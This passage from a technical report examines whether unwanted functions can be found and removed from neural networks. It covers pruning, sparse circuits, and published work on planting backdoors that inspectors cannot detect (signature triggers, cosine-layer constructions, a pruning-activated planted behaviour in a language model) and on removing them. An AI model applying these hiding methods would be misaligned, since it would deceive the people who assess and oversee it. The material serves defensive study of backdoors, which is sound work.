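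Suppose 20 neurons each have ten inputs, including both inputs of a particular pair. Deleting one neuron lowers the reading for that pair from 1 to 0.95 and also affects the 44 other pairs among the neuron's inputs. Deleting all 20 removes the pair but damages up to 880 others. If the unwanted function were a combination of this kind, such as one that cancels the warning when the height reads 777 feet, deleting neurons would be a very clumsy way to remove it.

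In this construction, the number of neurons grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, or roughly with its square root if the inputs are themselves in superposition. But this saves neurons only at enormous sizes. Shi and colleagues estimate that the logarithmic term alone is about 25 billion for a million inputs. Using one neuron per pair would require about 500 billion neurons, but the 25 billion leaves out a factor that grows as the permitted error shrinks.

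Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that sharing has a limit. If one design must be able to compute any list of pairs in any order, each list needs a different setting of the weights. Ten outputs have 3,628,800 possible orders, which take 22 bits to specify, and for *m* outputs the number of bits grows like *m* log *m*. A layer with *n* neurons has about *n*² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most on the order of *n*² / log *n* features. The number of features a layer can store, by contrast, can grow exponentially with *n*. Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their limit and makes no errors when few inputs are on.

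Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 neurons could compute about 100,000 features. There would be 100 features per neuron but ten weights per feature, so features could share neurons heavily without having to share weights. Shi and colleagues add that the bound applies to a design that has to handle a whole family of tasks, and that a network for one specific task may need less.

Later theory suggests that functions which share neurons also tend to fail together. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions a layer needs for a later layer to read every pair from it. When very few features are active at once, driving the average number of errors toward zero takes twice as many dimensions as getting all the answers right almost every time. This is because many pairs depend on the same readings, so an unlucky case can make many of them wrong at once.

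Evidence on whether training produces such arrangements comes from very small networks. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a network with 50 neurons trained to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features and ignored the rest. This looked like computation in superposition, but other researchers traced the advantage to the set-up, which had mixed the features together. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing. When they trained with the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network spread the error over all 100 features, with five to seven neurons used for each feature and each neuron serving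 10 to 12 features.

### Neurons that seem to have one job

Large language models mix functions within neurons less thoroughly than the theory allows. For example, Voita and colleagues found a neuron for the word "weather", and even the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues formed some neurons with a single meaning.

Small groups of neurons can also carry out a recognisable function. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". About 200 of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons were enough for this task. The model's preference for the correct verb survived almost intact when all the other feed-forward neurons were held at their average outputs, and nearly vanished when only these 200 were held at theirs.

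In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million passages of text for neurons that repeatedly mattered together in the same model, without choosing the functions in advance. They found thousands of groups. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Setting the six to zero changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and setting all of them to zero except these six and four others that rank among the most important in more than 20% of passages changed it by only 0.08. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so an engineer who tested neurons one at a time could easily have missed the group.

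If this rule had been unwanted, deleting six neurons would have removed most of it, but the tests do not show that the deletion would be harmless elsewhere. Shilov and colleagues attribute a passage to a group of neurons only if the group is necessary and sufficient there, which leaves out passages where the six neurons matter together with many others. The groups also account for only a fraction of what the model does. In 10.3% of new passages, a group explained the contribution of at least one layer, and in 3.3% it explained the contributions of at least twelve layers. The remaining passages may involve larger sets of neurons, or the search may have missed some groups.

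Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, directly measured how much removing the parts important to one task damages others, using five models and six tasks such as addition and science questions. For each example, they listed the 10% of neurons that mattered most, then picked out those that appeared on at least half of a task's lists. Removing these neurons hurt that task far more than the others, but they made up only about 4% of a typical list, and the rest changed from one example to the next. For larger components (attention heads and whole feed-forward layers), about 89% of a typical list recurred by one ranking method, but removing one task's components hurt other tasks almost as much as their own. An assessor would want a part that is both specific to a function and involved every time the function runs.

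An unwanted function may have a rare trigger, so neurons that specialise in rare inputs matter here. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for such neurons in the last feed-forward layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia language models. They held each neuron at its average output and measured how much the model's error on rare tokens changed. About 1% of the neurons had far more influence than the trend among the others predicted. When they tested common tokens the same way, they found no such group. The activity of these neurons was somewhat coordinated, but they did not form separate clusters, and rare tokens reached them through the same attention heads as other tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that the specialisation is distributed, not modular.

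An unwanted function would be hard to remove from a group of neurons that influence rare tokens, because that influence does not show what else each neuron does. The group also helps process rare tokens in general, so deleting it would harm wanted responses to rare words along with any unwanted ones. An engineer can delete scattered neurons as easily as adjacent ones, so scattering alone would not protect the function.

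### What a sparse autoencoder finds

If neurons are the wrong units, directions may be better ones. Researchers look for these directions by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It describes a layer's outputs as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and training adjusts the list until the sums closely match the outputs. Researchers then label each direction, or feature, by looking at the inputs that activate it. Adler and Shavit cite a study that found about 12 million features in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The study's researchers thought the full set was probably orders of magnitude larger.

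An assessor could search the labels for a feature that no requirement mentions. That would be useful, but it would not identify weights to delete. In the example with three features, a perfect autoencoder would return the directions of A, B and C. To erase B, an engineer could remove from the neurons' outputs whatever lies along B's direction. This is equivalent to setting B's weights to zero and also changing the others:

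| Feature | Weights before | Weights after erasing B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.43 |
| C | −0.5 and −0.87 | −0.75 and −0.43 |

B is gone, and the network can still tell A from C, although each now reads 0.75 until someone rescales the readings. The engineer removed the function by changing weights that A and C depend on, without deleting either neuron.

Real autoencoders are less reliable than this. Shilov and colleagues point out that autoencoders are trained to reconstruct a model's activations, not to capture its computation, so a feature can be readable without being used. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights allows a reader to extract every pair of inputs, although nobody trained it to compute any. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had hardly moved from their random starting points scored almost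 as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

A transcoder gets closer to the computation because it learns to imitate how a feed-forward layer turns inputs into outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared 13 transcoders with the layers they imitate. In late layers, about half or more of the activity came from features that nearly copied a single neuron. The other features did not match how the layer responds to small changes in its input. They also varied between training runs, which makes them a poor basis for changing a network. For one layer, about 9,800 of some 32,000 features reappeared in a second run, and 7,600 of those were near-copies of neurons.

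Even the copied neurons were not always simple. At their highest outputs, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over a wider range of outputs they responded to several unrelated things. A label based on the strongest examples can therefore miss a second function. Parameter decomposition addresses the problem of removal more directly by splitting the weights into components.

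### Sharing is common but not compulsory

Because functions can share neurons in all these ways, a developer cannot assume that an unwanted function will occupy a separate part of the network. Inspecting and approving each neuron, or each labelled feature, would not rule out an unwanted function.

A network can still have a separate part for each function. A network with one neuron for every pair of inputs computes the same thing as Hänni and colleagues' construction. It is larger, but an engineer can delete any pair from it without affecting the others. The 50-neuron network changed its arrangement when the researchers changed only how they penalised errors. How much functions share parts therefore depends on the particular weights and the training that produced them. Developers have some control over both, for instance by training a network to have few non-zero weights.

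Hinton and colleagues thought that a system would still need separate modules for completely different kinds of things, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module. An engineer might then be unable to delete one pattern but could remove the module that contains it.

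## Pruning what the data do not seem to need

Engineers routinely prune trained networks, deleting large parts without knowing what those parts do, usually to make the network smaller and faster. They score every weight or neuron by how much it seems to matter, set the lowest-scoring ones to zero, and often train the rest briefly to make up for the loss. Some repeat this several times. Pruning could replace the search for dead code if it reliably deleted the functions nobody needs, which depends largely on how the weights or neurons are scored.

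### Two scores that disagree

The magnitude score is the size of a weight, ignoring its sign. It needs no data, but Serra and colleagues point out that small weights can be important. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues proposed an alternative called Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates how much the network's error would rise without the weight. If a weight changes by a small amount *d*, the error changes by about:

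slope × *d* + ½ × curvature × *d*²

The slope is the first derivative of the error with respect to the weight, and the curvature is the second. Removing a weight *w* means changing it by −*w*. Training tends to stop where the slope is close to zero, so only the second term remains:

**Optimal Brain Damage score** = ½ × curvature × *w*²

For the landing-gear network, let the error be the squared difference between the pruned and the original output, averaged over the three tests. The curvature is then twice the average squared derivative of the output, and the score is the average of (weight × derivative)². Neuron 2's weight to the output is −0.5, and its derivatives in the three tests are 1.3, 0.3 and 3. Its score is (0.65² + 0.15² + 1.5²) / 3 = 0.90. These are the scores for all nine weights:

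| Weight | Value | Optimal Brain Damage score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1, on *g* | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 1, on *h* | −1 | 0.07 |
| Neuron 1, to output | 1.5 | 0.37 |
| Neuron 2, on *g* | 1 | 0.17 |
| Neuron 2, on *h* | 1 | 0.35 |
| Neuron 2, to output | −0.5 | 0.90 |
| Neuron 3, on *g* | −1 | 0.75 |
| Neuron 3, on *h* | 1 | 3.07 |
| Neuron 3, to output | −1.5 | 0.82 |

Magnitude pruning would first remove the weight of −0.5, although that weight has the second-highest Optimal Brain Damage score. Optimal Brain Damage would first remove neuron 1's weight on *h*, which is twice as large in magnitude.

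Both pruned networks still pass all three tests, but both are wrong. Without the weight of −0.5, the output is 1.5 × (*g* − *h*), so the warning comes on below 1,000 feet instead of 500. Without neuron 1's weight on *h*, it comes on below 1,250 feet. Retraining could repair the first network, such as by changing neuron 1's weight on *h* from −1 to −2, but only if the training examples include flights between 500 and 1,000 feet.

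The second score is also a poor estimate here. Removing neuron 1's weight on *h* raises the error by 0.82, not the estimated 0.07, because it switches neuron 1 on in the test at 2,000 feet, where the neuron was off and had a derivative of zero. Each score is also calculated as if all the other weights stay. Once neuron 3's weight to the output is gone, its weight on *h* can be removed without raising the error, despite having the highest score in the table.

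### What pruning costs a language model

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes the usual procedure for pruning language models. Engineers run the model on calibration text, choose which weights in each layer to set to zero so that the output stays close to the original, and may then adjust the remaining weights to compensate. They judge the result by perplexity on other texts. The calibration text there comes from C4, a large collection of web pages. The people who compiled C4 discarded every page with a curly bracket to keep out code, so a weight that matters only for code could easily look unimportant.

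Two common methods are Wanda and SparseGPT. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the signal that reaches it in the calibration text. This score is closely related to the one in Optimal Brain Damage, which is half the curvature times the squared weight. If the error is the squared change in a neuron's own weighted sum, the Optimal Brain Damage score equals the square of Wanda's, up to a constant factor. SparseGPT uses the curvature more fully and adjusts the weights it keeps.

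*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) reports scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion weights, before and after pruning. In the rows marked 2:4, pruning removed two of every four neighbouring weights, a regular pattern that some chips can process faster. The last column concerns an unwanted behaviour that the researchers had planted in the model.

| Version | General knowledge (%) | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) | Planted behaviour appears (%) |
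|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 71.1 | 84.1 | 70.1 | 0.1 |
| Magnitude, 20% removed | 70.0 | 66.3 | 64.0 | 92.2 |
| Wanda, 20% removed | 70.1 | 85.2 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| SparseGPT, 20% removed | 70.4 | 83.6 | 72.0 | 24.9 |
| Wanda, 50% removed | 62.6 | 64.1 | 36.6 | 99.5 |
| SparseGPT, 50% removed | 65.2 | 69.7 | 35.4 | 62.1 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 47.3 | 27.5 | 2.4 | 81.9 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 53.8 | 32.0 | 5.5 | 34.7 |

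A method that uses data can remove a fifth of the model's weights with little effect on its scores on these tests. Removing half lowers the scores much more, especially for coding. The required pattern matters too, since the 2:4 versions also lose half their weights but score far lower than the versions in which the method could freely choose which weights to remove.

The researchers had altered the model so that the planted behaviour would stay hidden until someone pruned the model. Nobody would expect an ordinary model to respond like this, but the result shows that pruning can activate functions as well as remove them. A weight with a low score may keep another function from running, just as deactivated code needs a mechanism that keeps it switched off. An engineer who removed 20% of the weights and then checked only general knowledge would have seen a drop of about one percentage point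 and might have missed the planted behaviour.

### A sample instead of a requirement

Unlike deleting line 7 of the landing-gear program or a neuron proved never to fire, pruning changes what the system does in operation. An engineer who prunes a network knows only that a weight made little difference on a sample, and the method does not involve checking the weight against a requirement.

Scoring weights by their average effect on error is a particular problem for rare functions. Suppose one weight matters in only one of 10,000 examples, and removing it raises the error on that example by 1. The average error rises by 0.0001. Another weight helps slightly on every example, and removing it raises the error on each by 0.001. The first weight's score is a tenth of the second's, so it is pruned first, even if the network needs it to meet a requirement.

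Image classifiers provided early evidence that pruning reduces accuracy unevenly. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues looked for images on which pruned networks tended to give different answers from unpruned ones. According to a summary by Serra and colleagues, the loss of accuracy fell disproportionately on a fraction of the classes, the images most affected were those the original network already classified poorly, and pruned networks coped less well with noise and adversarial examples. Difficult images are not necessarily rare, and they may not be listed as a separate group in a network's requirements. Still, overall accuracy did not show which images the pruned networks got wrong.

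Pruning also harmed some of the language model's skills more than others. When SparseGPT removed half of the model's weights, its coding score fell by about half, but its general knowledge score fell by only about a twelfth. In Gemma2-9B-Instruct, a model from another company, the same pruning lowered the coding score by about 41% and the general knowledge score by about 7%. Developers should repeat every requirement-based test after pruning, but that may not be enough, because the pruned landing-gear networks passed all of theirs.

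### Deleting a planted backdoor

A rare function that nobody asked for is exactly what an assessor would like pruning to delete. The nearest test of this idea comes from Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*. They studied backdoors, which are unwanted functions that someone plants in a network during training and that respond to a secret trigger. The white square in the corner of a digit is an example. They reproduced three backdoors from earlier research:

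- A face recognition network learned to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The researchers added the sunglasses to the training images of 180 of 1,283 people.
- A speech recognition network learned to report the next digit, such as "4" instead of "3", when a recording contained a certain noise. They added 300 altered recordings to 3,000 normal ones.
- A traffic sign network learned to misclassify any sign with a yellow sticky note on it.

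All three networks did well without the trigger, so a user who checked only their accuracy would have accepted them.

The defence resembles a coverage check. The defender runs the network on clean inputs (those without the trigger) and records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer that scans for local patterns in the image or sound. The defender then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops once accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by more than 4%.

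Liu and colleagues observed roughly three phases. The first neurons the defender deleted were inactive on all inputs, and deleting them changed nothing. Next were neurons that the trigger activated but clean inputs did not, and deleting them disabled the backdoor. Finally, the defender began to delete neurons that clean inputs activated, and accuracy fell. The backdoors stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. Since the defender does not know the trigger, they can't tell when the backdoor has stopped working, so they have to continue until accuracy falls.

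The researchers also tried fine-tuning, or training the network a little longer on clean inputs, and combining it with pruning, which they call fine-pruning. The table gives the success rate of each backdoor. For the traffic signs, where any wrong answer counts as a success, this rate is the share of the network's normal accuracy that is lost because of the sticky note.

| Network | No defence (%) | Pruning only (%) | Fine-tuning only (%) | Both (%) |
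|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 77 | 13 | 44 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99 | 35 | 92 | 29 |

Fine-tuning alone often failed because the neurons behind the backdoor were inactive on clean inputs, so further training left their weights unchanged. Pruning removed those neurons, and fine-tuning, which took only minutes, repaired the damage to normal behaviour. After both steps, accuracy on clean inputs was unchanged for face recognition, 0.2 percentage points lower for speech recognition and 2.4 points higher for traffic sign recognition.

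This is good evidence that an unwanted function can occupy neurons of its own, and that a defender can delete it without knowing what it is. Liu and colleagues remark that ordinary software has no equivalent, because no automatic method can rewrite part of a program's functionality from scratch. An assessor would still object that a loss of 4 percentage points on the 1,684 speech recordings in the test set would mean about 67 more misclassified digits, and that nobody checked whether a requirement covered them. The method would also delete a wanted function if its trigger was missing from the clean inputs, and fine-tuning on the same kind of inputs could not restore it.

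A backdoor can also share neurons with normal behaviour, and deleting inactive neurons then leaves it in place.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the concern is whether an inspector can find a backdoor at all. The paper imagines a bank that pays another company to train a network for approving loans. The company could secretly arrange for the network to approve any application in which the customer changes a few digits of the requested amount. It calls a backdoor undetectable if no algorithm that runs in polynomial time can distinguish the altered network from an honestly trained one. (Running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

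One of its constructions uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The company adds a part to the network that treats some digits of each input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, this part overrides the network's normal answer. Without the secret key, nobody can find in polynomial time even one input on which the altered network and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

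The guarantee of undetectability covers inspectors who can run the network but not look inside. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the added part from someone who reads the weights. In a straightforward version, the neuron that detects a valid signature would stay inactive in every test, much like an uncovered line of code, and deleting it would disable the backdoor. Proving whether it could ever fire would be harder, because an input that activates it would contain a forged signature. Fine-tuning might not remove the backdoor, because they prove that any network can be converted into a somewhat larger one that gives the same outputs and whose weights do not change under ordinary training.

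A second construction stays hidden even from an inspector who has every weight and all the training data. It applies to a network with a single layer of neurons that use the cosine function:

decision = sign of [*w*(1) × cos(2π(*s*(1) + *b*(1))) + *w*(2) × cos(2π(*s*(2) + *b*(2))) + …]

Here *s*(1) is neuron 1's weighted sum of the inputs and *b*(1) is its bias. The weights and biases inside the cosines are fixed random numbers, and training sets only the outgoing weights *w*.

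A dishonest company tampers only with the random numbers. It draws them so that adding one secret pattern to any input shifts every *s* by approximately a whole number plus a half. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term changes sign. The total therefore changes sign too, and a loan application that the network would have rejected is approved.

Every neuron in this network contributes to both ordinary decisions and the backdoor, so none responds only to a trigger, and deleting one removes a term from both. An assessor who compared the network with one that has no backdoor would find the same layout, equally ordinary-looking weights and the same test performance. For this kind of network, one can prove, given an assumption about cryptography, that an unwanted function may have no separate part.

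The result covers only networks with one layer of random neurons, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Anyone who sees an input with and without the secret pattern can subtract one from the other to recover the pattern and use it themselves. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the backdoor gives its owner little advantage, because someone without the secret can efficiently find even more effective ways to manipulate the network. An honestly trained network of this kind may therefore be nearly as easy to fool as a backdoored one.

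### Whether the assumption still holds

The cosine construction relies on a problem called continuous learning with errors, or CLWE. A solver receives many random vectors, each with a number between 0 and 1. The solver must decide whether the numbers are also random or whether each one comes from multiplying its vector by a secret vector, adding a little noise and keeping only the part after the decimal point.

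Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced the problem in *Continuous LWE* (2020). They proved that an efficient method for solving it would make it possible to solve hard lattice problems efficiently with a quantum computer. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find two points that are very close together. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) proved a similar result that does not need a quantum computer.

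In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that it exploits the extra algebraic structure that some lattices have. Cryptographers often choose these lattices because they make encryption more efficient. The proofs about CLWE concern arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure.

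The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, drew the same distinction in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that such systems are secure against quantum computers. So the assumption behind the cosine construction still stands, and confidence in it has probably grown. The 2022 paper also describes a similar backdoor for a layer of random ReLU neurons, but that one depends on a different problem, finding a hidden cluster of mutually connected points in a random graph.

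For some deeper networks, undetectability no longer needs any such assumption. Bogdanov and colleagues consider networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer has random weights that training does not change, and it compresses *n* inputs into a much smaller number *m*.
- In the remaining layers, small changes never cause very large ones, or the reverse.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of a digital image.

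The trainer chooses the first layer together with a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an input changes the input considerably but hardly changes the output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish this network from an honestly trained one. If the first layer compresses *n* input values into *m* numbers, the statistical distance between the two kinds of network is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million input values and 100 numbers, that is about 1%.

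The proof also implies that honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs of inputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer knows where one weakness is, and in that sense the backdoor is the trainer's knowledge rather than something added to the network. An assessor could not remove it by deleting part of the network, because the weights contain nothing that an honest network lacks.

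### Removing a function without finding it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The idea comes from ordinary software. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers for 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To add *x* and *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it to add the two results. Repeating this with different random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets *x* + *y* wrong when given *x* and *y* directly.

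The same trick works for a network if the correct answers follow a simple rule. The landing-gear network should output *g* − 2*h*, which is a straight line in the height when the gear is up. Suppose it had an unwanted exception that turned the warning on at exactly 777 feet. A defender could run the network at 300 and 2,000 feet instead. The outputs are 0.4 and −3, so the line through them falls by 2 for every thousand feet and gives −0.55 at 777 feet, which correctly leaves the warning off. Goldwasser and colleagues choose such points at random, repeat the calculation and take the median.

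Their method needs no access to the weights and no new training data, and the number of questions does not grow with the number of inputs. But the network must be very accurate. To guarantee a given precision for a network with 784 inputs, the network's answers must be more than 15,000 times as precise on most inputs. They have further methods for polynomials and for functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has a comparably simple formula for what a photograph shows or how a sentence should continue. They describe the work as preliminary evidence that the approach could be useful in practice.

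The exception at 777 feet is still in the weights after this treatment, but the system almost never gives the network an input that would trigger it. However, the method has the same weakness as pruning, because the straight line would also leave out a different response at exactly 777 feet if a requirement called for one.

### A compact set of weights behind harmful answers

The theorems show that some unwanted functions are not confined to a separate part of the network, but functions that arise in ordinary training may be easier to isolate. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found an example in three language models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. Developers had trained the models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get around such refusals. The researchers looked for the weights a model uses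 when it does write a harmful answer.

They started with examples of harmful answers and calculated a score for each weight:

score = weight × slope of the error

The error is large when the model assigns the harmful answer a low probability. Setting the weight to zero changes the error by about minus this score, which is the first term in the formula behind Optimal Brain Damage. That term vanishes for data on which training has finished, but it is informative for answers the model has learned to avoid. A strongly negative score means that removing the weight would make the harmful answer less probable. The researchers took the weights with the most negative scores, excluded those that were also important for ordinary tasks, and set the rest to zero.

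The researchers removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, which is 40,000 to 80,000 in the model with 8 billion. Harmful answers became much less frequent and less useful, even when the researchers used strong methods to get around refusals. Most other abilities remained largely intact. Removing random weights of similar size, or the weights that came next in the ranking, did not have this effect. Removing the weights found using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Those weights hardly overlapped with the ones that mattered for trivia questions.

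Orgad and colleagues give the strongest evidence so far that an engineer can remove an unwanted function, in this case writing harmful answers, from a large language model by deleting a few weights. The removal is less clean than deleting a line of code. The pruned models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests, including some for financial advice. They could still recognise harmful requests and explain the dangers, and further training on harmful examples largely restored their ability to write harmful answers. The deleted weights also do not contain the whole function. A model left with only those weights produces nothing useful, so they are more like the line that calls a shared routine than the routine itself.

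Unlike a coverage check, the method also starts from a behaviour that the researchers already knew they wanted to remove and had examples of. An assessor looking for something like the exception at 777 feet has no examples, because nobody knows that the exception exists. Not every ability is this easy to isolate, since the same method failed to separate factual knowledge from the model's other abilities.

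Training in refusal seems to have helped separate harmful answers from useful abilities, since models without it showed much less separation. In OLMo3-7B, which the researchers could examine at successive stages of training, the separation grew gradually. Until the model had been trained to prefer acceptable answers to harmful ones, they could suppress harmful answers only by making it refuse. The developers had not been trying to concentrate the ability to produce harmful answers in a few removable weights, so training with that aim might concentrate it further.

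## Networks trained to have few non-zero weights

Pruning a finished network starts from whatever arrangement training produced. Developers can instead limit the number of non-zero weights during training, so that functions have fewer connections to share. This could help with the landing-gear network, which has nine weights but needs only three: a single neuron with a weight of 1 on *g*, −2 on *h* and 1 to the output. The smaller network computes max(0, *g* − 2*h*), which is positive only when the gear is up and the height is below 500 feet. The warning never comes on if the weight on *g* is removed, and it comes on at every height when the gear is up if the weight on *h* is removed. An assessor could trace each of these weights to a condition in the requirement.

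### Zeroing weights during training

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with very few non-zero weights at OpenAI to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then fewer and fewer over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. The remaining weights can adapt after each cut, so selecting by size is less of a problem here than in a finished network, where size is a poor guide to which weights matter. A zeroed weight can also return, because each step updates all the weights before the largest are selected.

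Many neurons die during this training. To limit this, the procedure leaves each neuron at least four non-zero weights. Gao and colleagues suspect that this keeps some irrelevant neurons alive. That would make an assessor's work harder, because an assessor could delete a neuron whose weights were all zero.

They then looked for the parts of each model that perform 20 simple tasks. Each task is to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a double or a single quotation mark at the end of a string. A program learns an on-off switch for every node, which is a neuron or another point where a number passes from one table of weights to the next. Switching a node off means holding it at its average value over the training data. The program switches off as many nodes as it can while the model still gives the right token a typical probability of about 86%. The remaining nodes and the connections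 between them are called a circuit.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models without the limit on weights) that predicted code equally well. Switching off everything outside a circuit left the model able to do the task. Switching off only the circuit made the model much worse at the task, so the model needs the circuit for that task, though the circuit may also serve others.

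A dense model can also do a task with few neurons, as Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement, but each of those neurons has thousands of weights. An assessor tracing a function from one neuron to the next needs few connections as well as few neurons.

### Nine connections that close a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Each token carries a list of numbers, called channels, through the model, and every layer reads some channels and adds its results to others. The table follows the nine connections with round numbers in place of the real ones:

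| From | To | Connections | Double quote | Single quote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening token | Neuron for double quotes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opening token | Neuron for single quotes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both neurons | Channel 985 (any quote) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both neurons | Channel 460 (type of quote) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Channel 985 | Key | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Channel 460 | Value | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Value | Output at the last token | 1 | 0.94 | −0.94 |

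The key and the value are used by an attention layer, which computes a number called the query from the last token and multiplies it by each token's key. The layer then averages the tokens' values, giving each token a share proportional to *e* raised to that product. If the query is 1, the opening quote has a key of 5, and ten other tokens have keys of 0, the opening quote's share is *e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + 10), or about 94%. The last token receives 0.94 after a double quote and −0.94 after a single one, and the sign determines which closing quote the model gives the higher probability.

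An engineer could disable this function by cutting the last connection, much as a programmer deletes the line that calls a shared routine. Deleting a whole neuron would be riskier, because the circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections that the two neurons, the query-key pair and the value have to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning throughout the training data, but others do not.

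### Finding a fault by reading a circuit

Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Dense models of similar ability also made errors on long lists.

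This comes close to what a coverage check is for. The researchers read part of a program, noticed behaviour that nobody had asked for, and found an input that triggers it. A tester working only from a requirement to close brackets correctly might never have tried such a long list.

The method is slow, however. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the researchers chose circuits that looked simple. The bracket circuit is also less separate from the rest of the model than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and parts that the short description leaves out have another 1,217.

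### Circuits that mislead

The full model may not use the small, readable circuit found for a task. Drori (2026) repeated the work in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, using models trained on SimpleStories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but on a third only some of them did. Drori then ran the search program on a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although nobody had trained the model for this task. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

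In another experiment, Drori ran the search 100 times on a task with two names, using only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. When both names had the same gender, the full model still chose the right pronoun 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong one. These circuits matched the model on the sentences used to find them but worked differently. Drori attributes this to the search method, not to sparse training. Most of these searches set the unused nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

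Yan, Huang and colleagues found a related problem in a sparse model they had trained (*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, 2026). On two of four tasks, removing the circuit extracted for the task hardly hurt performance or even improved it. An engineer who deleted such a circuit to remove a function would leave the function working.

The most encouraging test of removal comes from Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained models to write the next step of formal proofs, some of which needed one logical rule and others several. In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, they removed the nodes that belonged to a circuit for combined rules but not to the circuits for the separate rules. Accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy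 on the separate rules stayed above 99%. The removal was selective, but on some tasks the model kept most of its ability to combine rules.

### What sparsity costs

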